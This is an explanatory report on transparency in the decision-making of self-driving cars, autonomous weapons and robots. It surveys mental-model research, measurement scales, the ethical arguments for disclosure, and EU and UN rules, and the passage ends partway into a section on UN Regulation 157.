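# Transparency of decision-making in self-driving cars, weapons and robots, and how it changes people's understanding of them

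## What transparency, mental models and perceived human-likeness mean

A machine is transparent if people can inspect its goals, inputs and decision process, or if it reports these to them. Researchers study transparency in self-driving cars, weapons and robots because these machines can injure or kill, and because the people who ride in them, operate them or stand near them often form wrong ideas of how they work. In 2018 Holly Wilson, Joanna Bryson and Andreas Theodorou argued that all agents whose decisions have high societal impact should have transparent decision-making algorithms, so that people deal with them knowingly and by consent. In their virtual-reality experiment, people who were told why a self-driving car had hit one pedestrian rather than another understood the decision better, and saw the car as less human-like and its act as less intentional, than people who were not told.

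The claim concerns high-impact autonomous agents. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft transparency standard from the engineers' association IEEE, which defines an autonomous system as one that can make decisions itself in response to input, with varying degrees of human intervention. "High-impact" means that a bad decision can take away somebody's life, health or liberty. A music recommender is autonomous in this sense, but hardly high-impact. An automated driving system (the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human driver for all or part of a trip) is both. So is an autonomous weapon system, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

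### Four things called transparency

Writers on robots do not agree on what "transparency" means. Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots*, found it defined as the opposite of unpredictability, as the robot's offering explanations of its actions, and as the extent to which users understand the robot's abilities, intentions and constraints. If transparency means understanding, as in the last definition, an experiment cannot test whether transparency improves understanding. It is safer to use the word for what the machine and its makers disclose, and to treat what people think about the machine as a result to measure.

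*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports that the IEEE has ratified P7001, its transparency standard. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of what the machine did, and in a form that is meaningful to that stakeholder. The draft names five groups of stakeholders: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses. These groups need different things, and the word "transparency" is used for at least four different things.

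Open code and design documents let experts examine a machine before anyone depends on it. Safety certifiers benefit most. Winfield and colleagues say certifiers need at least a technical specification and evidence of how the maker tested the system. They may also need the source code, the test benchmarks and, for a system that learns, the composition and origin of its training data. This information is of almost no use to a passenger. It may not be enough even for an expert, and the drafters left open whether a deep neural network counts as transparent if someone can inspect every part of it and still not understand the behaviour that emerges.

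A live display of internal state shows which goal or rule is active while the machine acts. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2016), in *What Does the Robot Think?*, made one for a small tracked robot that ran on a reactive plan. A reactive plan is a set of prioritised goals, each with a trigger condition, from which the robot picks its next action. This robot had six goals, including roaming, backing away from near obstacles and looking for a human, and the display highlighted each one as it became active. Programmers use such displays to find faults. Operators and onlookers can also use them if they have time to look and can understand the labels.

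An explanation after the event is an account of why the machine did a particular thing, meant mainly for users. Winfield and colleagues imagine a care robot with a "why did you just do that?" function that answers in plain language. A more ambitious version would also answer questions about the future, such as what the robot would do if its owner fell down. According to *Slam the Brakes* (Wilson and Theodorou, 2019), the car in the virtual-reality experiment offered this kind of transparency by reporting which characteristics of the pedestrians had influenced its decision. But an explanation, unlike the code, is a summary made by a person or a machine, and it can be wrong. Its faithfulness, the degree to which it reports what actually produced the decision, is separate from how clear or convincing it sounds.

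Records for investigators follow the model of the aircraft flight recorder. They hold time-stamped sensor readings, commands and movements. More demanding versions also include the machine's high-level decisions and the reasons for them. Accident investigators read the records first, and then lawyers, expert witnesses and whoever settles the insurance claim rely on the investigators' findings.

A machine can be transparent in one way without being transparent in others. A perfect log of a weapon's decisions would let an inquiry reconstruct a strike afterwards, but it wouldn't help the operator decide whether to call the strike off. So a demand for transparent algorithms is incomplete unless it specifies who they should be transparent to and when.

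### Mental models, and why people model machines on people

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that people carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads and use it to try out actions before taking them. A mental model of a machine is a person's internal picture of how the machine works, used to predict and interpret what it does. *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie, 2020) uses the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird's distinction between functional understanding, of what a robot does, and structural understanding, of how it works. For example, a driver may know that a car brakes for cyclists without knowing how it recognises them.

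This account of how mental models go wrong comes from Donald Norman, who wrote on the psychology of everyday objects. The designer has a fairly complete model of the system but never speaks to the user, who has to infer a model from the product alone. Norman also observed that the resulting models are incomplete and unstable and may contradict themselves, which makes them hard to measure. Forming a good model is even harder with a remote robot, which its operator may see only as a dot moving on a screen.

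When people have little information about a machine, they fall back on what they know best, which is other people. Wortham and colleagues point out that the human ability to read others developed among humans and animals, and relies on assumptions that may not hold for a machine. The best-known description of this habit is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as an agent that acts sensibly on its beliefs and desires. One could instead reason from what its makers built it to do (the design stance) or from its physics (the physical stance). The intentional stance works very well against a chess computer. The player asks what a sensible opponent would do next, and doesn't need to consider the circuits or believe that the computer is conscious.

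Mind attribution means ascribing thoughts, intentions or feelings to a machine. *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024) notes that whether a person attributes a mental state to a robot depends on what that person believes, regardless of what is going on inside the robot.

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes three factors that determine when people see nonhuman things as human. Elicited agent knowledge is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to apply, effectance motivation is the wish to explain and understand what another agent does, and sociality motivation is the desire for company. Effectance motivation bears most directly on transparency. *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* summarises the theory as saying that people are more likely to explain a thing by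 human intentions when it is uncertain or hard to interpret. If so, a machine should seem less human when its rules are disclosed, because people have less need for a human-style explanation.

However, that result does not necessarily follow from the theory. An explanation in fluent first-person speech ("I stopped because I saw a child") is itself a human cue, so it could make the machine seem more human-like through elicited agent knowledge. The effect of transparency may therefore depend on its form, and experiments that use different forms may get different results.

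Perceived human-likeness is how far a person sees a machine as having human traits, and many authors call it anthropomorphism. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, complain that researchers confuse it with the human features that designers build into a robot, such as a face or a voice. Either can occur without the other, since people may see a machine with no human features as wilful or considerate, and may not see a robot with a carefully made face as a person at all. Most cars and weapons have no face, so any human-likeness that people see in them has to come largely from their behaviour and from what people hear about it. People can also interpret the same behaviour differently, so a robot that backs away from an approaching person may seem frightened to one observer and polite to another.

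Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo (2010) argue in *Social Cognition Unbound* that seeing an agent as human-like affects whether people consider it accountable for its actions and deserving of moral care. Someone who sees a self-driving car as human-like, for example, may blame the car itself for what it does.

### How researchers measure these things

Researchers usually measure perceived human-likeness with the Godspeed questionnaire, which Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009) put together in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety* for engineers without training in psychology. In its anthropomorphism part, participants place the robot on a five-point scale between the two ends of each of five word pairs: fake/natural, machinelike/humanlike, unconscious/conscious, artificial/lifelike, and moving rigidly/moving elegantly. Cronbach's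 alpha, which measures how closely answers to a set of items correlate, ranged from 0.86 to 0.93 in the samples for which the paper reports figures, above the customary minimum of 0.7.

That is good evidence that the five pairs measure something consistently, but weak evidence about what they measure. The HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024), a review from George Mason University, found no test of the questionnaire's factor structure (whether the items really group as its makers say) or validity in the original paper. The database rates the questionnaire at 23%, although the reviewers ticked four of their thirteen checks, which would make 31%. Phillips and de Visser add that the anthropomorphism items mix judgements of appearance with attributions of mind. A car's score could fall because people think it less conscious or because they think it moves stiffly, so it is better to ask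 about mind attribution separately.

Understanding is harder to measure. The most demanding method is to ask people to explain in their own words what the machine is doing and why, then score their answers against the design. Wortham and colleagues did this with viewers of a video of their robot, giving each answer 0 for inaccurate, 1 for partly accurate and 2 for accurate. They asked four questions but dropped one, about why the robot stopped every so often, because it proved ambiguous, so the maximum total was 6. The total measures mental model accuracy, which is how closely a person's picture of the machine matches its real goals and rules. The method needs a known list of those goals and rules to mark against, which a reactive plan provides but a large neural network does not.

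In a prediction task, participants see a new situation and say what the machine will do. The researcher counts the correct predictions and doesn't have to grade written answers. The task works whether a neural network or a plan controls the machine, because the researcher only has to run the machine to check the predictions. However, participants can be right for the wrong reasons.

The easiest way to measure understanding is to ask people whether they understand. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues describe earlier work in which operators rated statements about what autonomous vehicles were doing and why, before and after an explanation. The most developed questionnaire of this type is the TOROS scale of Angelopoulos and colleagues, which measures perceived transparency. They began with 64 statements and cut them to 26 after trying them on 322 people who looked at pictures of a robot on its way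 to a charging station. They then tested the 26 in English, German and Italian on another 901 people, who watched videos of the humanoid robot Pepper. The statements fall into three groups, called illegibility, explainability and predictability. Participants rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree with statements such as "The robot's overall functioning is a mystery to me".

TOROS detects differences in what a robot discloses. Average ratings for the more and the less transparent videos differed by about two standard deviations, a very large gap. The German version fitted the three-group structure less well than the other two, and average scores are not strictly comparable across the languages. A deeper limitation, shared by all self-ratings, is that no item has a right answer. "I feel confident in predicting the robot's next moves" measures confidence, which a fluent but false explanation might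 raise as much as a true one. In the robot pilot study, about two-thirds of those who saw the video without the live display said they understood the robot's objective, but their group averaged 1.86 out of 6 on the scored questions.

Suppose, for example, that Ana rides to work in a self-driving car that slows down every weekday morning outside a school, where children crowd the pavement. A message on the screen reads "Slowing: school". Ana concludes that the car watches for children and slows down for them. In fact it slows because its map sets a lower speed for that street in school hours, whether or not children are there. Ana would rate her understanding 6 out of 7, and she would do very well on a prediction task that covered only weekday mornings. On Saturday a children's football match ends in the same street and the pavement is just as crowded. She expects the car to slow, but it drives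 on at the ordinary limit. The message was true but too short to distinguish her mental model from the correct one, and only a test that included a Saturday would have revealed her mistake.

Ana's mistake also matters for trust. Calibrated trust matches how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand, so a person can trust a machine too much on one street and too little on the next. Winfield and colleagues write that transparency both builds and calibrates a user's confidence. Building confidence also calibrates it for a nervous passenger in a good car, but Ana on a Saturday would need to trust the car less. They also cite evidence that explanations made people over-confident in a model. A rise in trust alone therefore does not show that trust became better calibrated. To show that, researchers need to test a machine that is reliable in some situations and unreliable in others, and check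 whether people's trust follows the difference.

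## Arguments for and against requiring transparent decision algorithms

Improving people's understanding of a machine would not by itself justify requiring its makers to disclose how it makes decisions. Makers might argue that thorough testing is enough. The five main arguments for a requirement concern consent, safety, deception, responsibility and the reasons owed to victims. These arguments support different requirements, and some are much stronger for cars than for weapons.

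### Consent

The researchers who ran the virtual-reality car experiment wanted people's dealings with high-impact machines to be fully informed and consensual. One can put their argument as two premises. First, it is wrong to expose people to a serious risk without their informed consent. Second, people can't give informed consent to a risk that depends on a machine's decision rules unless they know roughly what those rules are. So whoever makes or sells such a machine should disclose its rules.

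The argument for transparency is convincing for the passengers of a self-driving car. If a carmaker programs its cars to swerve into a wall rather than hit a group of pedestrians, a buyer could reasonably refuse to ride in one, but only if the carmaker tells her about this before she gets in. A summary would be enough, since patients consent to operations without studying anatomy.

Pedestrians benefit less from transparency than car buyers do, because knowing the car's rules doesn't let them refuse to share the street with it. At most, it helps them object as voters when a city decides whether to allow the cars. The argument from consent is even weaker for autonomous weapons, because the people they attack don't consent to any weapon. It does apply to the soldiers who operate the weapons or fight beside them, although soldiers under orders are not as free to refuse as car buyers.

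### Safety

Wortham and colleagues argue that designers should make machines transparent, especially where users are vulnerable or mistakes are dangerous, because people who act on a wrong mental model of a machine may get hurt and transparency makes these models more accurate. The risk from a wrong mental model is separate from whether the robot is safe. For instance, a cyclist who expects a car to drive on may crash into it even if the car obeys every traffic rule.

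The main objection is that people can predict a machine, and rely on it, without knowing why it does what it does. Doctors likewise prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is sure how lithium stabilises mood. Surgeons, by contrast, long preferred radical mastectomy on the plausible theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from coming back, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. If tests are a better guide than explanations, regulators should ask for test results. A rule that allowed a transparent car but banned an opaque one that crashed half as often would lead to more deaths.

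Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, makes a similar argument about weapons. Many autonomous weapons already in service contain little or no artificial intelligence. A close-in weapon system, which shoots down incoming missiles, recognises threats mainly by their speed and heading. Its crew needs to know when it will and won't work, but not why it picks each target.

More advanced weapons will be harder to predict. Wood takes an example from a report by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, about a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Nobody can know in advance exactly what the drone will do, because nobody knows what it will find. But an army that sends a soldier into the tunnels has the same problem. Wood thinks the important question is whether the operator can predict what the drone will do if it meets a given obstacle.

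Wood doubts that explanations would help much during a mission. If a weapon operates without human oversight, nobody is there to read them. If an operator can override it, she may have only seconds, and a short explanation may leave out the factor that is about to cause a mistake. A complete one would take too long to read and might require an engineer's training. Explanations could also lead commanders to believe that anybody with general training can run any system. He concludes that explanations mainly help designers and the people who look for faults after a mission.

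*Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications* (2024) argues the opposite, that explainability is crucial for autonomous weapons because military personnel need to understand the reasons for a system's actions to check that they fit military objectives and ethical standards. That is a good reason to explain a system's choices in exercises and reviews, but an explanation doesn't help an operator who has a few seconds to act.

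Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that trust does not require transparency. He borrows a distinction from the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman between four things people may mean by "trustworthy": reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. Wood thinks people could reasonably call an opaque targeting system capable, reliable and even ethical if it worked as intended in every test, under a wide range of conditions, and always held fire when the target was unclear. He compares the system's operator to a dog handler, who can't inspect the dog's reasoning but learns from long familiarity when it is likely to misbehave. Wortham, in *What's that robot thinking?*, instead hopes that transparency would make trust unnecessary, because people would always know what robots were doing.

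If a regulator could have only one, test results would be more useful than explanations. But a test covers only the conditions that the testers thought of. Ana's car, which slows outside the school because of its map, would pass any test on a weekday morning. Someone who could read its rule would know at once what it would do on a Saturday. The comparison with dogs is also limited, because a software update can change a machine overnight, and the handler's experience may then mislead her. Wood also writes mainly about trained professionals, whereas a pedestrian meets a car for a few seconds, too briefly to get to know it. She needs some sign of what the car is about to do, but she doesn't need to know why.

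### Deception

In 2010 a group of academics drafted the Principles of Robotics, which the EPSRC, a British research council, published in 2011. Under the fourth principle, designers should not make robots deceptive to exploit vulnerable users, and robots' "machine nature should be transparent". The reasoning is that exploiting people by deceiving them is wrong, and that a robot that seems to have feelings it lacks can deceive people in this way. Theodorou, in *AI Governance Through a Transparency Lens*, claims that some developers have deliberately used human-like cues to deceive their users. Wortham, in *Using Other Minds*, argues for a broader moral responsibility to make robots' true machine nature transparent.

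The broader duty needs the further premise that designers should prevent misunderstandings they can foresee and easily correct, even unintended ones. Several people who watched Wortham's robot were sure that it was trying to throw something into a bucket, although nobody had arranged the room to mislead them. If deception requires an intention to mislead, the robot's designers deceived nobody. The premise seems right for a car, whose passengers may stop watching the road because its friendly voice makes them think it is looking after them, but it is less obvious for a robot vacuum cleaner.

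Even for self-driving cars, avoiding deception doesn't require disclosing the decision algorithm. Passengers need to know that they are dealing with a machine and what it can't do. The argument against deception doesn't apply to a weapon's targets, since armies deceive their enemies on purpose, but it does apply to operators, who could be misled by a display that suggests more judgement than the weapon has. More disclosure also doesn't always reduce deception. In Wortham's experiments, a talking robot made viewers much more confident that they understood it, and he wonders whether talking robots deceive people more easily than silent ones do.

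### Responsibility

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, assumes that we can fairly hold people responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. With an ordinary machine, the operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do. This transfers control, and therefore responsibility, from the manufacturer to the operator. This arrangement fails when the machine learns. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings while in use. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, because the machine has caused harm and nobody had enough control over it to be held responsible.

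Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. His argument against such weapons runs roughly as follows:

1. An army may use a weapon only if we can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. We can't fairly blame the programmers, who could neither predict nor control what the weapon would choose to do.
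3. We can't fairly blame the commander, whose orders did not determine its choice.
4. We can't blame the machine, because blame implies that we could punish it, and no machine in prospect can suffer.
5. So no army may use such a weapon.

Transparency could partly close the responsibility gap that Matthias describes. He contrasts neural networks with older expert systems, whose rules people can inspect and correct at any time. An operator who knows a machine's rules and can switch it off meets his conditions for responsibility. But she has to know the rules before the harm occurs, and a log can only show afterwards that she ignored a warning or that the manufacturer hid a fault.

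Transparency is less effective against Sparrow's argument. His example already includes possible reasons for the aircraft's actions, such as calculating that prisoners would be too burdensome to guard or aiming to frighten other soldiers. Knowing these reasons doesn't make anyone responsible, because Sparrow attributes the lack of responsibility to the machine's autonomy, and a fully transparent machine could be just as autonomous.

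Wood replies that whoever deploys the weapon is its handler and is responsible for the decision to release it. Sparrow considers a similar answer, that an officer who deploys an autonomous weapon accepts the risk that it will go wrong, as an officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that shells will land off target. He agrees that existing autonomous weapons are similar enough to artillery for this to hold. But he thinks it becomes unfair to blame the officer as weapons make more of their own choices, and he compares such weapons to child soldiers, whom their commanders don't fully control and who are too young to bear responsibility. Wood objects that children are far less predictable than any weapon an army could lawfully use. Whether it is fair to hold a commander responsible therefore depends largely on what she could know about the weapon's behaviour when she launched it,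 and disclosure in advance, including honest test results, makes it fairer.

Disclosure can also help manufacturers escape blame. Sparrow accepts that a manufacturer who makes a weapon's limitations clear passes responsibility for them to whoever sends it into battle. By the same reasoning, a carmaker could publish a long list of weaknesses and then blame passengers who never read it. A requirement to disclose should therefore not release the carmaker from liability. Matthias notes that society can spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault through taxes and insurance, but someone still has to establish what happened. Whom people blame in practice is a separate, empirical question.

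### Reasons owed to victims

Sparrow also holds that when enemies die in war, their grieving relatives are entitled to know why, including who was responsible and what reasons they had. This argument can also apply to anyone a machine kills or injures. People who cause serious harm owe their victims the reasons for it, and nobody can give the reasons behind an opaque decision, so people should not let opaque machines make decisions that could cause such harm.

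The weak point is the assumption that the reasons have to come from the machine. Suppose a self-driving car kills a man who is carrying a mattress across the road, because its software doesn't recognise him as a person. His family would want to know this, and a good log could show it. But they would probably care more about why the company put the car on the road with this flaw, and whether anyone had noticed it. Those answers are in test reports and meeting minutes. After an air strike, relatives would likewise want to know why the commander used the weapon there, as well as how it chose its target. An inquiry needs records to answer these questions, and a display on the machine would not help.

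### Whether people are any more transparent

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, agree that transparency is important, but worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. The reason, they suggest, may be that critics overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, who rejects their argument, sets it out in three steps:

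1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to worry that these systems should be more transparent.
3. So it is a mistake to worry about this.

Some psychological research supports the diagnosis. Young (2022) reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues attribute people's greater unease about algorithms to a mistaken belief that they understand how humans decide. Wood also points out that we trust other people without seeing into their minds.

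A human driver is probably more transparent than an opaque self-driving car in the ways that matter on the road. After hitting someone, she may sincerely give a false account of why she didn't brake, but a court can question her, and other road users can usually predict what she will do because they are human too. Her mistakes are also limited to the car she is driving, whereas a fault in a car's software affects every car that runs it.

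Even if algorithms were no more opaque than human minds, there could still be good reason to require more transparency from them. Investigators can't replay a driver's thoughts with the pedestrian one metre further to the left, but with the right records they can rerun software that way. It is reasonable to require better evidence when it is easy to collect. Cars, similarly, must meet crash-safety standards that horses could not, and this is not generally seen as an unfair double standard. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation. Weapons need better records for a further reason. A soldier can explain himself to a court martial and refuse an unlawful order, so an army that replaces him with a weapon loses both safeguards and should use better records to make up for some of the loss.

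The double-standard objection does succeed against anyone who demands a complete account of every internal step, since no human could give one.

### Seeing, understanding and controlling

People can inspect every part of a neural network and still not understand it. The drafters of P7001 left this difficulty open, and it is also an objection to requiring disclosure. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* argues that disclosing such algorithms adds little to anyone's ability to get answers. Understanding a decision also doesn't give people control over it. If a car has no brake pedal, a passenger who reads on the screen that it has not detected a pedestrian cannot stop the car.

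Adding explanations to an opaque system may make matters worse. Wood retells a 2019 example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which an image-recognition system examines a photograph of a dog. One heatmap marks the parts of the picture that counted as evidence for a Siberian husky, and another marks the evidence for a transverse flute. The two maps look very similar, but an operator who saw only the husky map would probably find it reassuring. Few researchers test whether their explanations work on people, according to *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025).

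Rudin concludes that when the stakes are high, engineers should use models that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a points score, instead of trying to explain black boxes after the fact. Experts can then find mistakes before anyone gets hurt. For example, a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients had done well in the past because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, so a hospital that relied on the prediction might have sent them home. In a readable model, a doctor could spot the rule about asthma and correct it.

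The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate. Rudin argues that they don't have to be, but this depends on the task. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on enemy radar signals, already follows simple rules. Nobody knows how to write a short list of rules for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, so a self-driving car will probably need a neural network for that. Its makers could still use readable rules, similar to the reactive plan in Wortham's robot, for what the car does once it has recognised someone. Investigators and certifiers could then check that part of the decision, but the car might still hit someone the network missed.

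### Secrecy

Disclosure also has drawbacks. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* lists the loss of privacy when data sets become public, the loss of companies' competitive edge, and the risk that people who know an algorithm will game it. Gaming is a problem for both cars and weapons. If everyone knows that a car always stops for a person in the road, a robber can stop it by standing there. An enemy who knows which signs a weapon uses to identify civilians and surrendering soldiers can imitate them. If the army then changed the weapon to ignore those signs, that would also endanger real civilians.

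These are good objections to publishing an algorithm, but a law can require transparency without requiring publication. A carmaker can show its code to a safety certifier in confidence, and can tell buyers about the car's limits without showing them the code. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, on military AI, describes transparency as partly a matter of access to information about systems, ideally so that a reputable body can evaluate or audit them. It notes that Israel has disclosed little about how the systems that generate targets for its forces in Gaza work, and that its assurances that humans remain involved have not satisfied critics. Without an audit, outsiders have to rely on the army's word, but an army may refuse to admit outside auditors, and auditors it chooses itself will convince fewer people.

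### What to show users and what to record

The arguments from consent, safety and deception support transparency to users, because they concern what people know before or while they use a machine. Passengers should be able to learn a car's general rules and limits before they ride. For safety, bystanders should also be able to see what the car is about to do, and a weapon's operator should be told where it is likely to fail. None of this requires disclosing source code, and the safety argument supports showing people a machine's reasons only if those reasons help them predict what it will do.

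Victims' claim to an explanation supports only keeping records for investigators. The argument from responsibility mostly supports the same thing, but it also implies that operators and commanders should know a machine's limits before they use it, since it is unfair to hold them responsible otherwise. If a weapon attacks without human oversight, transparency can help its users only before launch. After that, nobody is reading a display, so the records matter most.

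## What laws and standards require of self-driving cars and weapons

None of the main laws on self-driving cars or autonomous weapons requires companies or armies to publish a decision algorithm. Lawmakers have mostly required companies to give regulators evidence of safety, keep records for investigators and write instructions for users. The one broad European law requiring AI systems to be transparent excludes nearly all cars and every purely military system.

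### The EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. Annex I lists product-safety laws, and an AI system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that must pass an outside check under one of those laws.

According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026, the transparency duty in Article 13 requires the company that provides a high-risk system to make its operation clear enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Deployers are the organisations that use the system in their work. The provider must also give them instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy in tests, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger people, and how to collect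 and interpret its logs. The instructions have to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so Article 13 doesn't oblige every system to have that ability. Nor does it require the provider to give the instructions to the people a decision affects, such as customers turned down by a bank that uses a credit-scoring system.

Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person affected by a decision can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. This right applies only if the deployer relied on a system listed in Annex III, the decision had legal or similarly serious effects on the person, and they believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not apply where other EU law already grants the same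 right. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC says it wants these explanations to be good enough for people to challenge a decision. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, is less hopeful because the right overlaps with an older one in data-protection law.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amended the Act, postponed the high-risk duties, which are not yet in force. Article 13 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* page. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. That was the original date, so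 it is correct only if the Omnibus did not change it.

This gives little help to a person hit by a self-driving car. Before a carmaker can sell a model in the EU, an authority has to certify it, a procedure called type approval. The type-approval laws are listed in Section B of Annex I to the AI Act, and Article 2(2) exempts high-risk systems in products covered by those laws from almost all of the Act. Two of the few provisions that still apply require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements, including Article 13, into account when it writes new vehicle rules. So Article 13 may eventually affect cars through rules that have not been written yet.

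Article 86 doesn't apply to self-driving cars either, because Annex III doesn't list driving systems. The closest entry covers safety components in the management of road traffic, but it is in point 2 of the annex, the only point that Article 86 excludes.

Article 2(3) of the Act exempts AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. So a company that sold the same recognition software to an army and a police force would still have to comply with the Act when supplying the police.

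### What an explanation has to contain

The fullest legal account of what an explanation must contain comes from a dispute over a mobile phone contract. An Austrian operator refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because an automated check had rated her a poor credit risk. She asked Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which ran the check, how it had reached that result. The company's answer suggested that her credit was good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

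The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case (C-203/22) in February 2025, interpreting the General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The court held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

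The court therefore asks for explanations that are both faithful and clear. The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible story made up afterwards, and the requirement to be intelligible rules out a dump of source code. The court's suggestion about different data also fits machines other than credit scorers. Ana would have understood her car correctly if it had told her that it would not slow outside the school on a Saturday.

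Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed trade secrecy, but the court ruled that companies cannot withhold information on that ground alone. A company that claims secrecy must show the material to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. This resembles the compromise that lets a carmaker show its code to a certifier in confidence.

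*Enlightenment 4.0* (Sozialministerium, 2025), a manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, points out that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. It is doubtful that an injured pedestrian could use the ruling to get one. She would have to show that the car processed her personal data and made a decision about her in the sense of the Regulation. The carmaker would probably reply that the car had only steered around an obstacle, and the ruling doesn't settle that question.

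### EU rules for driverless vehicles

The main EU rules for vehicles that need no driver are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). They cover vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and cars that park themselves. Under an exemption scheme, owners can register no more than 1,500 vehicles of a type each year across the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared for lifting that limit, starting with automated valet parking, in which a car finds its own space at up to 30 km/h.

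Under EU approval rules, if a risk to human life is unavoidable, the driving system may not weigh people by their personal characteristics or rank the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside. This provision bears directly on the virtual-reality experiment often used to introduce this subject, because a car that chose between pedestrians by their characteristics could not lawfully be approved in the EU, even if it accurately reported its reasons afterwards. People can also learn something about the decision rule of every approved vehicle from this provision, without having to inspect one.

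Passengers must receive "adequate information" when safe operation or a hazard requires it. The vehicle must alert them immediately to a major failure and signal when it is about to pull over and stop. Passengers must also be able to stop the vehicle and, if the maker's safety concept relies on a remote operator, to call that operator. None of these provisions requires the vehicle to explain its ordinary driving, so Ana's car could slow outside the school every morning without displaying anything.

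The manufacturer must also write an operating manual that describes what the system does and the limits on its use, such as "no snow". The manual must include instructions for passengers, but only the owner, the operators and the national authorities have to receive it. Someone who hails a driverless shuttle may therefore never see those instructions.

For other road users, the safety argument mostly requires signals. The vehicle must indicate its manoeuvres, sound its horn where appropriate and switch on its hazard lights when it is about to stop because of a fault.

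The approval authority sees far more than anyone else. It receives an outline of the software architecture, an explanation of how the manufacturer decided on the system's logic, a description of what happens when parts fail, and the test results with their uncertainty. It can then run its own tests. The European Commission mentions one death in ten million hours of operation as a possible criterion for market entry, although manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. Under this approach, the authority mainly judges whether the vehicle is safe enough, and it can approve a neural network that no one fully understands if the evidence is good.

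The vehicle's recorder must log 17 kinds of event whenever the system is active, including the start of an emergency manoeuvre, a collision, a failure and a request to a remote operator. For each event it stores the date, time, position and software version, and the reason for the event "as appropriate". If the vehicle brakes hard and still hits a cyclist, investigators can learn when the emergency braking began and which software version was running, but the listed data don't include how the software classified the cyclist. Times need to be accurate only to within a second, in which a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres, though the log must at least show the order of events.

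The 2022 rules do not give the cyclist a right to this log and leave the question of access to other EU laws and national laws. In Germany, for example, the Road Traffic Act requires the keeper of an automated vehicle to arrange for its stored data to be given to people who need it for a claim after a crash.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will strengthen an injured person's position. It covers products, including software, that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can require it in an understandable form. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A carmaker may therefore lose a case because nobody can explain what its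 car did, which gives it a reason to keep better records than the law requires.

### The recorder in Regulation 157 and the new UN rules

Many vehicle rules begin at the United Nations, whose World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations writes technical standards that countries then adopt. Its Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate on motorways while a driver stays ready to take over.

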